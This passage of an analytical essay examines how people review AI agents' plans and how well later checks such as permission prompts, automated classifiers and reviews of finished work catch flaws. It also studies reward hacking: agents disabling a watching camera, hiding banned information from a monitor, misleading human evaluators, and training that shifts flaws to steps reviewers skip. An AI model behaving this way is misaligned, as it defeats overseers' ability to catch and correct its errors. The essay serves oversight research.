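In the invoice example, the reviewer looks at the last step and overlooks something that happened earlier, which is the opposite of what near-term bias would predict. The same could happen with the database plan. A reviewer who knows that deletions are dangerous might go directly to step 9, confirm that "the old table" is the right one and that the live website no longer uses it, and approve the plan. They would miss the loss because it also depends on steps 3 and 5.

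To catch a loss like this one, a reviewer has to take in several steps and then connect them. Suppose the chance of taking in each of steps 3, 5 and 9 is 80%, and someone who has taken in all three has a 50% chance of seeing what they do together. If these chances are independent, the reviewer will catch the loss about 26% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.26

The numbers are invented, but a reviewer can evidently read each step fairly well and still miss most harms of this kind. If near-term bias lowers the chance of taking in step 9 to 50%, the chance of catching the harm falls to 16%. Restoring full attention to step 9 would raise it only to 32%, because the reviewer could still overlook step 3 or step 5, or fail to connect the steps. Limits on how far ahead people think would make connecting the steps harder.

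Harm that depends on several steps also makes it easy to misread an experiment. If researchers recorded the flaw in the database plan as "step 9: deletes records that exist nowhere else" and most reviewers missed it, the result would look like neglect of a late step, even though an eye tracker might show that they had spent longer on step 9 than on any other line.

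## Leaving later steps to later checks

Skipping the last steps when reviewing a plan can be sensible. In the database plan, more than a week passes between approval and the deletion of the old table. By then the reviewer will know more, such as whether the tests failed or the company changed its mind. Passing over the deletion for this reason is an example of deferral, which means approving a later step without close review because someone can check it when the agent reaches it or after it is done.

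Reviewers who leave late steps to later checks catch fewer problems with those steps in the plan, just as careless reviewers do. But skipping over step 9 in the plan does little harm if the reviewer checks it properly when it comes up. So whether it's a good idea to wait depends mostly on how well the later checks work.

### The case for reading the first steps closely

One reason to concentrate on early steps is that the agent may never carry out the later ones as written. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported problems in real software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. The study also included plans with phases removed, added or reordered, and runs with no plan.

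How closely the agent followed the plan depended on which language model it used. It nearly always went through all four phases in order with Devstral-small, but often skipped the reproduction test with GPT-5 mini, especially on easy problems. Even when the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, successful runs with GPT-5 mini covered only 71% of the phases on average, compared with 99% for Devstral-small.

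Studying a step closely may waste time if the agent might skip it. Early steps can be skipped too, since the phase that agents skipped most often was the second of four. Late steps were more likely to be missed on a harder set of problems, where runs with two DeepSeek models often alternated between searching and fixing without reaching the final tests.

A step can also matter even when the agent doesn't follow it exactly. All four models solved fewer problems without a plan, including those that had followed it only loosely. Leaving out one phase could hurt results more than removing the whole plan, though part of that drop came from one model that began producing malformed commands. A reviewer who ignores the end of a plan, expecting the agent to improvise, may therefore miss steps that still affect the work.

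These plans were fixed instructions that nobody had approved, and all four models are well behind today's best. In the experiment with the planning tool Waypoint, which is closer to plan approval, agents in ordinary plan modes also failed to follow more than a third of the developers' requests.

Users notice such departures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of agents mishandling a task in Reddit posts. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Only 35 were about agents failing to adapt when circumstances changed. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents abandon plans, but they suggest that many of the changes are unwelcome. Someone who reads only the plan can't see what the agent will do instead, so later checks are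 necessary however carefully people read plans.

The early steps also deserve close reading because mistakes there can spoil everything that follows. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) studied 102 failed runs by coding agents, averaging about 52 steps each. For each run, annotators looked for the first step at which a different action would have led to success. To test their answers, they corrected that step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction, but probably not all 30.

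About 41% of these first decisive errors happened while the agent was still looking for the code to change, 42% while it was writing the fix, and 11% while it was checking the fix. The researchers kept only failed runs in which exactly one test failed, so the percentages may not apply to failures in general. The 30 corrected runs also don't show that a correction a few steps later would have come too late.

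The same study gives a reason to doubt later checks. Wang and colleagues built an AI tool to find the decisive error in a run. It identified the exact step in 52% of the runs, but in only about a fifth to a quarter of those where the error came in the first 20% of the steps. When it was wrong, it picked a step too late 81% of the time, by an average of 14.5 steps. It often chose the step where the mistake first showed up in the code. If an agent misunderstands the problem at the start, its later steps are all consistent with the misunderstanding, so there is no obvious point where the work goes wrong.

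People may be better at this than the tool, but they face the same difficulty. Someone who waits until step 9 of the database plan will see a request to delete a table, but the mistake that makes the deletion harmful is the two-year cut-off in step 3, which the agent applied more than a week earlier. The risk of early errors is a good reason to read the early steps carefully, but it doesn't make skipping the late ones safe.

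### What the choice depends on

We can state the choice more exactly. Reading step *k* closely now is worthwhile if

*s* × *f* × *d* × *m* × *L* > *c*.

The table gives the meaning of each term and an invented value for a fairly ordinary step.

| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance that the agent carries out the step as written | 0.6 |
| *f* | Chance that the step is flawed | 0.05 |
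| *d* | Chance that the reader notices the flaw now | 0.5 |
| *m* | Chance that later checks miss it | 0.1 or 0.864 |
| *L* | Loss if nobody catches it | 500 minutes |
| *c* | Cost of reading the step closely | 2 minutes |

Out of 1,000 steps like this one, the agent would carry out 600 as written, and 30 of those would be flawed. Someone reading the plan would notice 15 of the flaws. If later checks miss only 10% of those 15, reading prevents an average of 1.5 losses, which saves 750 minutes. But reading all 1,000 steps takes 2,000 minutes, so it isn't worth the time.

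If later checks miss 86.4% of the flaws, reading the same 1,000 steps prevents about 13 losses and saves 6,480 minutes. That is 6.48 minutes per step, more than three times as long as it takes to read one. The two calculations differ only in *m*, the share of flaws that later checks miss. With these values, reading a step takes as much time as it saves when *m* is about 0.27, so deferral makes sense only if later checks catch at least 73% of the flaws that the reader would have noticed in the plan.

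The formula also shows why a careful person who is neither tired nor short-sighted might read the top of a plan more closely than the bottom. The agent is more likely to carry out the next step as written than a step a week away. A mistake in an early step may do more harm because later work builds on it, and the reader has less time to catch it before the agent acts.

The formula leaves out the time spent redoing work when a later check catches a flaw. Suppose that rework takes 100 minutes. With *m* at 0.1, the expected saving from reading now rises from 0.75 to 2.1 minutes, just enough to justify reading. Leaving a step to a later check is therefore less attractive when a late correction means undoing a lot of work, even if the check is very reliable.

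The formula also treats each step separately, but a reviewer's chance of noticing the loss of customer records at step 9 depends on whether they have read steps 3 and 5. Deferring any one of the three steps therefore makes reading the other two less useful.

### Checking when the agent asks permission

A permission prompt lets the reviewer check an action again just before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them.

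The two rates aren't directly comparable. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, while a plan has many parts a user might want to change, and a user may reject it over a small misunderstanding. Still, people evidently do object to plans. Someone who leaves a step to a later prompt moves the decision from a check where people often object to one where they almost never do.

To measure how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, which gives the value 0.864 for *m*.

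Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Late steps tend to come up after many other prompts, so a reviewer who leaves the deletion in a long plan to a later check may be least likely to examine it then.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

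Anthropic also had a reason to present prompts as ineffective, because it was arguing for auto mode, its automated alternative. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that prompts can fail badly, but it may be far too low for developers protecting their own work.

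Developers say they are more careful with dangerous requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 69.2% said they were less willing to allow deletions than other actions. One interviewee asks why a deletion is needed and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it personally.

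But a third of the respondents also said they had become less careful about permission requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. People may intend to check the dangerous requests and still miss one that arrives among fifty routine ones.

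Sometimes the agent doesn't ask before a later step. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A reviewer who plans to look at step 9 when the agent asks may have turned off that prompt months ago.

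### When software does the later check

Auto mode did much better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including all but 6 of the 143 that people had stopped, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. That gives an *m* of about 0.11. With the other example values, reading the step now would save only 0.83 minutes, so leaving it to the later check would be reasonable.

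These were commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, Anthropic found that the automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, the check counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

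This is especially a problem for someone who approves a plan without reading all of it. They may expect the automated check to stop a harmful deletion, but the software may treat their approval as consent to the deletion. In that case, neither the person nor the software would have reviewed it. Anthropic hasn't reported a test of this, so we don't know how often it happens.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm in each. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing risky work may prefer to approve each action themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

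The automated check is also designed to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Step 3 of the database plan is none of these, so the check probably wouldn't block it.

### Checking the finished work

Some practitioners accept plans they don't fully understand because they can reverse the changes later. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they checked the result once the agent had finished. Unlike reading the plan, this lets the reviewer test what the agent did.

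In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent flaw that broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples, change it, or ask the agent about it.

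Participants fixed the silent flaw in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who miss a flaw at this stage are therefore unlikely to keep looking.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of the agent's code beyond the required automatic checks, but often it couldn't have exposed the flaw. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't expose this. A participant had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a flaw but didn't realise what it meant.

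The share of flaws fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the average of 39% depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. Experience probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the flaws and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more carefully if the consequences had been serious.

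Participants also wore glasses that tracked their eye movements. Those who fixed the flaw moved their eyes less often, but this pattern was unreliable when the researchers compared each person's successes with their failures. Time was a better indicator of success, with people spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The analysis covered how often and how far people's eyes moved, so it can't show whether they skipped particular lines.

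A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came in the task right after one where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the difference may be exaggerated. If it is real, eight steps that have gone smoothly are likely to make a reviewer less suspicious of the ninth.

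### Checking an agent's record of its work

An agent can also keep a record of what it did, so a reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct its work from the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use such records to find errors. The agent in the study looked up information on the web and recorded its actions in text and screenshots.

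In a first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for three tasks, and they could edit its plan before it started. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of the 12, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Nobody could have found this error in the plan, because the agent made the estimate while carrying the plan out.

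The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

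Participants were also more confident with the new interface, especially when they were wrong. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary interface. The study was small, so these differences are uncertain, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance. But the study found no sign that the clearer record helped people catch more errors.

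An earlier test of three designs suggests why people accept wrong answers. Participants often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". If people judge the finished work partly by whether the plan made sense, the later check isn't fully independent of the first. A reviewer who found the database plan reasonable may find the result reasonable for the same reason.

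These participants were in some ways better placed than an ordinary user. Their only job was to judge the answers, they could search the web themselves, and half of the answers were wrong. Several said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life.

### How reliable the later checks are

The table shows the formula's results with the measured miss rates and the other example values unchanged. Reading the step takes 2 minutes, so deferring it makes sense only where the expected saving is less than 2 minutes.

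| Later check | Flaws missed | Expected saving from reading now |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts, all testers (Anthropic) | 86% | 6.5 minutes |
| Permission prompts, after 50 or more (Anthropic) | About 95% | 7.1 minutes |
| Finished code with silent flaws (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 61% | 4.5 minutes |
| Finished web research (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 46% | 3.4 minutes |
| Automated check, real cases (Anthropic) | 17% | 1.3 minutes |
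| Automated check, testers' commands (Anthropic) | 11% | 0.8 minutes |

With these values, all the human checks miss too many flaws to justify deferral, while both results for the automated check are good enough to justify it. The comparison is rough because the flaws differed between studies and experimenters had deliberately made some hard to find. The miss rate in the formula should also cover only flaws that the reader would have noticed in the plan. Those are probably easier to spot than average, so later checks may catch more of them than the table suggests.

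Two checks together should also miss less than one. If a person misses 86% of flaws at the permission prompt and 61% when reviewing the result, and the misses are independent, about 52% of flaws get past both checks. That is still about twice the break-even rate. The same person may also overlook the same flaw twice, which would push the combined rate higher.

The value of *m* may also be highest for the most severe failures. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure, and the users expected the more severe kinds to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions about written scenarios rather than measured detection rates, and people who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less severe and easier to notice.

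If the pattern is real, using average values in the formula makes deferral look safer than it is. Suppose half of all flaws would waste 100 minutes each and later checks miss 10% of them, while the other half would waste 900 minutes each and later checks miss 90%. The averages are 500 minutes and 50%, which give an expected saving of 3.75 minutes per step. Calculating each half separately gives 6.15 minutes, because most of the lost time comes from 900-minute flaws that later checks miss.

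### Steps that nobody can undo

Leaving a step to a later check is easiest to defend when mistakes are quick to fix. If a flawed step would take 50 minutes to fix, reading it saves at most 0.75 minutes on average, even if nobody checks it again. Many edits to code under version control are this quick to fix, because the earlier versions are kept. Most steps in a typical coding plan may therefore not be worth two minutes of close reading.

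It can also be reasonable to put off reviewing a step that could do more harm, if a reliable check will definitely take place before the damage is done. The agent has to stop for that check, and the person or software doing it has to know enough to recognise the flaw. A prompt that shows only a command doesn't provide enough information for this.

Irreversible steps are more worth reading in advance because the loss can be so large. If losing the customer records would take up 10,000 minutes of the company's time, or about four weeks of full-time work, reading the step saves time on average unless later checks miss fewer than about 1.3% of the flaws. No miss rate in the table is close to that low. With the automated check's miss rate of 11%, two minutes of reading would save an average of 16.5 minutes.

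Checking the result afterward can't undo an irreversible step. A reviewer who examines the finished migration can discover that records are missing, but can't bring them back. Preventing the loss requires a check before the deletion, such as a permission prompt or an automated check. The model in *When Should Users Check?* addresses where an agent should stop for such checks, but a stop helps only if the reviewer examines the step carefully.

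Whether someone can undo a step may depend on the rest of the plan. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider whether they can reverse an action when deciding what to allow, and one relied on backups to do so. But a reviewer who skips step 9, which deletes the old table, because there are backups at the start may not notice that step 5 destroys them. The permission prompt for the deletion won't necessarily show that the backups are gone.

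A reviewer can't know that a late step is safe to defer without looking at it and the steps it depends on. As a practical compromise, they can scan the whole plan for deletions, payments, messages and anything that makes data public, read those steps closely, and leave most of the others for later. In the database plan, this scan would find the cleared backups, the deleted table and the email to customers. The reviewer would still have to read step 3 to find out whether the new database contained everything in the old table.

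## What approvals teach an agent when reviewers miss later steps

A reviewer's decision can affect more than one task if a company uses it to train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce more of the kind of output people rate highly. Some companies collect this feedback from ordinary use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours.

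If reviewers look mainly at the first steps of a plan, they will reject plans with early flaws more often than plans with late ones. An agent trained on their decisions would then produce fewer early flaws, and a larger share of the remaining flaws would be in the later steps, which reviewers check least.

### How late flaws could take over

Suppose an agent writes two versions of a plan equally often, with the same flaw at step 2 in one and at step 10 in the other. 60% of reviewers notice the flaw at step 2, but only 20% notice it at step 10. Reviewers reject the plan if they notice the flaw and approve it otherwise, so they approve the first version 40% of the time and the second 80% of the time.

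Now suppose that each round of training multiplies a version's frequency by its approval rate. The late-flaw version becomes twice as common relative to the other in every round, and after five rounds it leads by 32 to 1:

(0.8 / 0.4)⁵ = 32

The agent doesn't need any intention to deceive. Reviewers remove more of the early flaws, and training reproduces what they leave.

The comparison so far leaves out sound plans, which training would also favour. The table includes them, starting with 80% sound plans and 10% for each of the two flawed versions.

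| | Sound | Flaw at step 2 | Flaw at step 10 | Flawed and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| After five rounds, if reviewers approve all sound plans | 96% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 3% |
| After five rounds, if reviewers approve 70% of sound plans | 80% | 0.6% | 19.5% | 16% |

In the second row, training on biased approvals still helps, because the agent makes far fewer flawed plans. But reviewers catch only about 21% of the flawed plans, down from 40%. In the third row, flawed plans are as common as at the start, and nearly all the flaws are at step 10. This could happen if a sound plan needed extra steps that reviewers found tedious. Rejections that affected all three versions equally would make no difference.

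### What the example assumes

The detection rates are invented, and the gap between them is wider than any in the code review experiments. With the rates measured for the discount error in the five-file experiment, the late-flaw version would lead by about 11 to 1 after five rounds. The lead would be only 2.4 to 1 with the rates for the missing `break` statement, and chance could explain the whole difference between those rates.

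The example also assumes that the same flaw can occur at either step, but in the database plan, the agent can't delete the old table before copying it. In such cases, training would shift the agent toward kinds of flaws that naturally come late, rather than move the same flaw to a later step. Reviewers might also start checking late steps more carefully once enough of them had gone wrong.

The multiplication has some theoretical support. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied models repeatedly trained on whichever of their own outputs people picked. When people choose from very many outputs, each output's frequency grows in proportion to a measure of how much they like it. Growth is slower when they choose from only a few.

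Mixing in other data also limits the effect. If half of each round's examples came from the agent's original even mix of the two flawed versions, the late-flaw version's share would level off at about 64%.

Developers often limit the change in another way, by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this kind of training to explain why models come to agree with users' false beliefs. In the ideal case, the final frequency of an output is proportional to

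(original frequency) × *e*^(*β* × reward),

where a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. If the reward is the approval rate, the late-flaw version ends up ahead by *e*^(0.4*β*) to 1. That is about 1.5 to 1 when *β* is 1, and it reaches 32 to 1 only when *β* is about 8.7. More training doesn't push the ratio past this limit.

There is also evidence that imperfect checks can favor errors a model already makes without teaching it new ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined models trained with automatic tests that accepted some wrong answers. The wrong answers that got through were mostly of kinds the models had produced before training. The study didn't detect the steady growth that the 32-to-1 example predicts, but its sample was too small to rule it out.

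### Feedback after the plan has run

Suppose the company later discovers 90% of the losses that flawed plans cause, and training rewards a plan only if a reviewer approved it and the company found no loss from it. The early-flaw version now earns a reward 4% of the time and the late-flaw version 8%. The late-flaw version still doubles relative to the early-flaw version in each round, because reviewers stop fewer of its plans. But if the mix starts as in the table and reviewers approve every sound plan, flawed plans of both kinds would fall from 20% of all plans to about 1.5% in one round.

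To remove the advantage of late flaws altogether, the company would have to score every plan on its outcome, including the plans reviewers rejected. It could do this by running every plan in a simulation.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback given before people learn the consequences with feedback given after. The researchers trained chatbots to give shopping advice, using another AI model in place of human raters. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. Then 200 people tried the chatbots.

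At first, users of the two chatbots were about equally satisfied, with average ratings out of 5 of 3.74 for the first chatbot and 3.69 for the second. After users learned whether their purchase met their requirements, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

A person approving a plan judges it before seeing its results. Feedback after the plan runs can help, but only if someone notices the outcome. For example, customers whose records are missing from a new database are unlikely to report the problem. Rewarding outcomes can also teach an agent to interfere with how people measure them.

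### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a way to train agents without rewarding that kind of interference. The method targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward in an undesired way through several steps that only work together.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ that maximises the immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later:

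*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[ Σ *γ*ʲ⁻ⁱ *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) ], summed over later steps *j*

An early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, although the discount factor *γ* can make later rewards count for less. It gets this credit even if nobody understands why it helped. For example, if an agent's final reward depended on a clean error log, training could favour an early step that switched the log off.

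MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Switching off the log would earn extra reward only if the overseer thought it was a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

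Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small tests, giving both the same feedback on each step.

| Task | With ordinary training | With MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote tests that were too easy, and the programs did badly on hidden tests | Earned less reward in training but did better on hidden tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hid the nationality in the tone of the text and used it to decide | Did about as well as possible without using nationality |
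| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality but almost never caught the hidden signal in the agent's wording. The agent described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt. Each step would have looked acceptable on its own, like the steps that together lose the customer records.

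### When the overseer has poor foresight

MONA depends on people's ability to see where a step leads, which is often limited. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the box task by adding random errors to the overseer's forecasts. The agent behaved as intended more consistently when the forecasts were accurate. Even with large errors, it could do the task without cheating if the researchers let it take somewhat more of its own future reward into account, but it cheated again when they let it look too far ahead.

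An overseer's random mistakes can partly cancel out over many examples, but near-term bias always favours the same kind of plan. An overseer who regularly misses what a step does later will therefore keep rewarding the same flaw. The experiment didn't test whether this happens.

Someone who approves a twelve-step plan all at once is judging one very large action, and MONA doesn't prevent undesired behaviour within a single action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each action no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Training on separate approvals for each step of the plan would fit MONA better, but the overseer would still have to foresee that clearing the backups at step 5 makes the deletion at step 9 dangerous.

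MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies if the overseer can't see why they're good. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed too little risk to justify this loss.

Letting the overseer see outcomes corrects poor forecasts, but it also gives an agent a reason to manipulate those outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. They therefore prefer forecasts made without seeing the result, and suggest dealing with misleading single steps by other means. Liang and colleagues' results, however, support using outcomes when people rate a chatbot's advice too early.

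There is little evidence so far on how MONA works with realistic overseers. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect forecasts in the box task with predictions from a trained model. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect forecasts. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, versus about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough.

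### Learning to convince evaluators

In the best-known experiment on how human feedback can reward hidden errors, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People judged the models' answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

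After the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one kind of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

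Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training software had cut the texts so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the model that assigned the rewards saw none of the text. When they fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they didn't repeat the tests with people.

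*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that shortened inputs are common and that real evaluators often can't check long sources. This is a weak defence of a claim about standard training, since a careful developer would try to avoid both problems. But these problems make the experiment more relevant to plan approval, where a reviewer who stops after one page also rewards a plan without seeing all of it.

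### Errors that move out of view

More recent experiments have used software as the evaluator, which lets researchers control exactly what it misses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against an exact checker and against deliberately weakened ones. With the exact checker, the average score rose from 0.73 to 0.87. With one of the weakened checkers, the model appeared to score 0.94, but its true score fell to 0.67. The model's behaviour changed in a way that checker couldn't detect, while its answers stayed a normal length.

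The effect can also take time to appear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical questions using either a weaker or a stronger AI grader. Answer quality with the weaker grader peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while quality with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. A company that checked its agent only early in training could miss such a decline.

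One possible remedy is to check some outputs thoroughly and use the results to correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out conditions under which such audits reduce accepted errors and make the model more accurate, and a simple simulation gave consistent results. For plans, an expert could read a random sample from beginning to end.

No study found so far has trained an agent on people's approvals and measured whether the flaws in its plans moved to later steps. The closest example from a real product is Cursor's Composer, which learned to avoid risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Composer had learned to avoid the penalty, but not by moving flaws to later steps of a plan.

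Even a clear shift towards later flaws wouldn't prove that reviewers had caused it. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model's remaining errors after reinforcement learning came on average about 72% of the way through its reasoning, compared with less than 55% for models trained in other ways. The model had become better at the early steps, so it got further before making a mistake, and no reviewer had overlooked the late steps.

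## Interfaces that bring later steps under review

An approval screen can make late steps easier to notice, move the review closer to when the agent acts, or help people see what several steps do together. Each design in the table mainly does one of these.

| Design | Distance it reduces | What the reviewer does | Tests on people reviewing agents' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important points open, detail folded away | Page | Comments on assumptions, decisions and tests | One controlled comparison, without seeded flaws |
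| Irreversible steps listed first | Page | Reads a short list before the plan | None found |
| Stops during the work | Execution | Checks the agent's progress at chosen steps | One experiment, on work already done rather than on plans |
| Approval phase by phase | Execution | Approves each phase just before it starts | None found |
| Predicting the end state | Causal | Writes down what the plan will leave behind | None found |
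| Questions about a step's assumptions or failure | Causal | Answers a question before giving a final verdict | One experiment, on plans for writing tasks |
| Imagining that the whole plan has failed | Causal | Lists possible causes | None found |

### Keeping the important points open

Waypoint, the planning tool built by Felder and colleagues, is meant for people who won't read everything. Each plan begins with the intended result, what the work will leave out, and which code and documents the agent could and couldn't inspect. The rest is divided into phases, each ending with a checklist of tests. Unusual decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected stay visible, as do important assumptions. Each assumption is labeled with its support: something the agent saw in the code, a claim from a named source, a test that will check it later, or nothing. Lists of edits, commands and code are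 hidden until the reader clicks on them.

This shortens the page and gives the reader something worth checking in the last phase as well as the first. In the database plan, leaving out customers who haven't ordered for two years would be an assumption, and the label should mark it as unsupported if nobody had asked for it.

Reviewers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text, or add and remove tests. All of this is optional, and anything they don't reject counts as accepted, because Felder and colleagues feared that a string of required confirmations would bring back the habit of pressing Enter without reading.

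In the experiment that compared Waypoint with ordinary plan modes, the 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with each tool. This produced 32 approved plans. Half of the developers started with Waypoint. The table shows some of what they asked for.

| Request | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
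| Limits on how the agent should build it | 7 | 6 |
| Changes to the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Instructions about running the session | 8 | 2 |

With Waypoint, the developers spent less effort on refining the plan and more on what the software should do and how to check it. The tool's controls may explain part of the increase in requests for tests, since eight of the developers' interventions were changes to a checklist, which plan mode doesn't have.

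Reviews took about ten minutes longer with Waypoint (18.0 minutes on average, against 8.2). Preventing one 500-minute mistake in every 50 plans would make up for that time. We can't tell from the experiment whether Waypoint did this, because the researchers planted no flaws. Agents carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features. So did 16 versions that agents built without any plan, which suggests that the tests were too easy to reveal a benefit from careful review.

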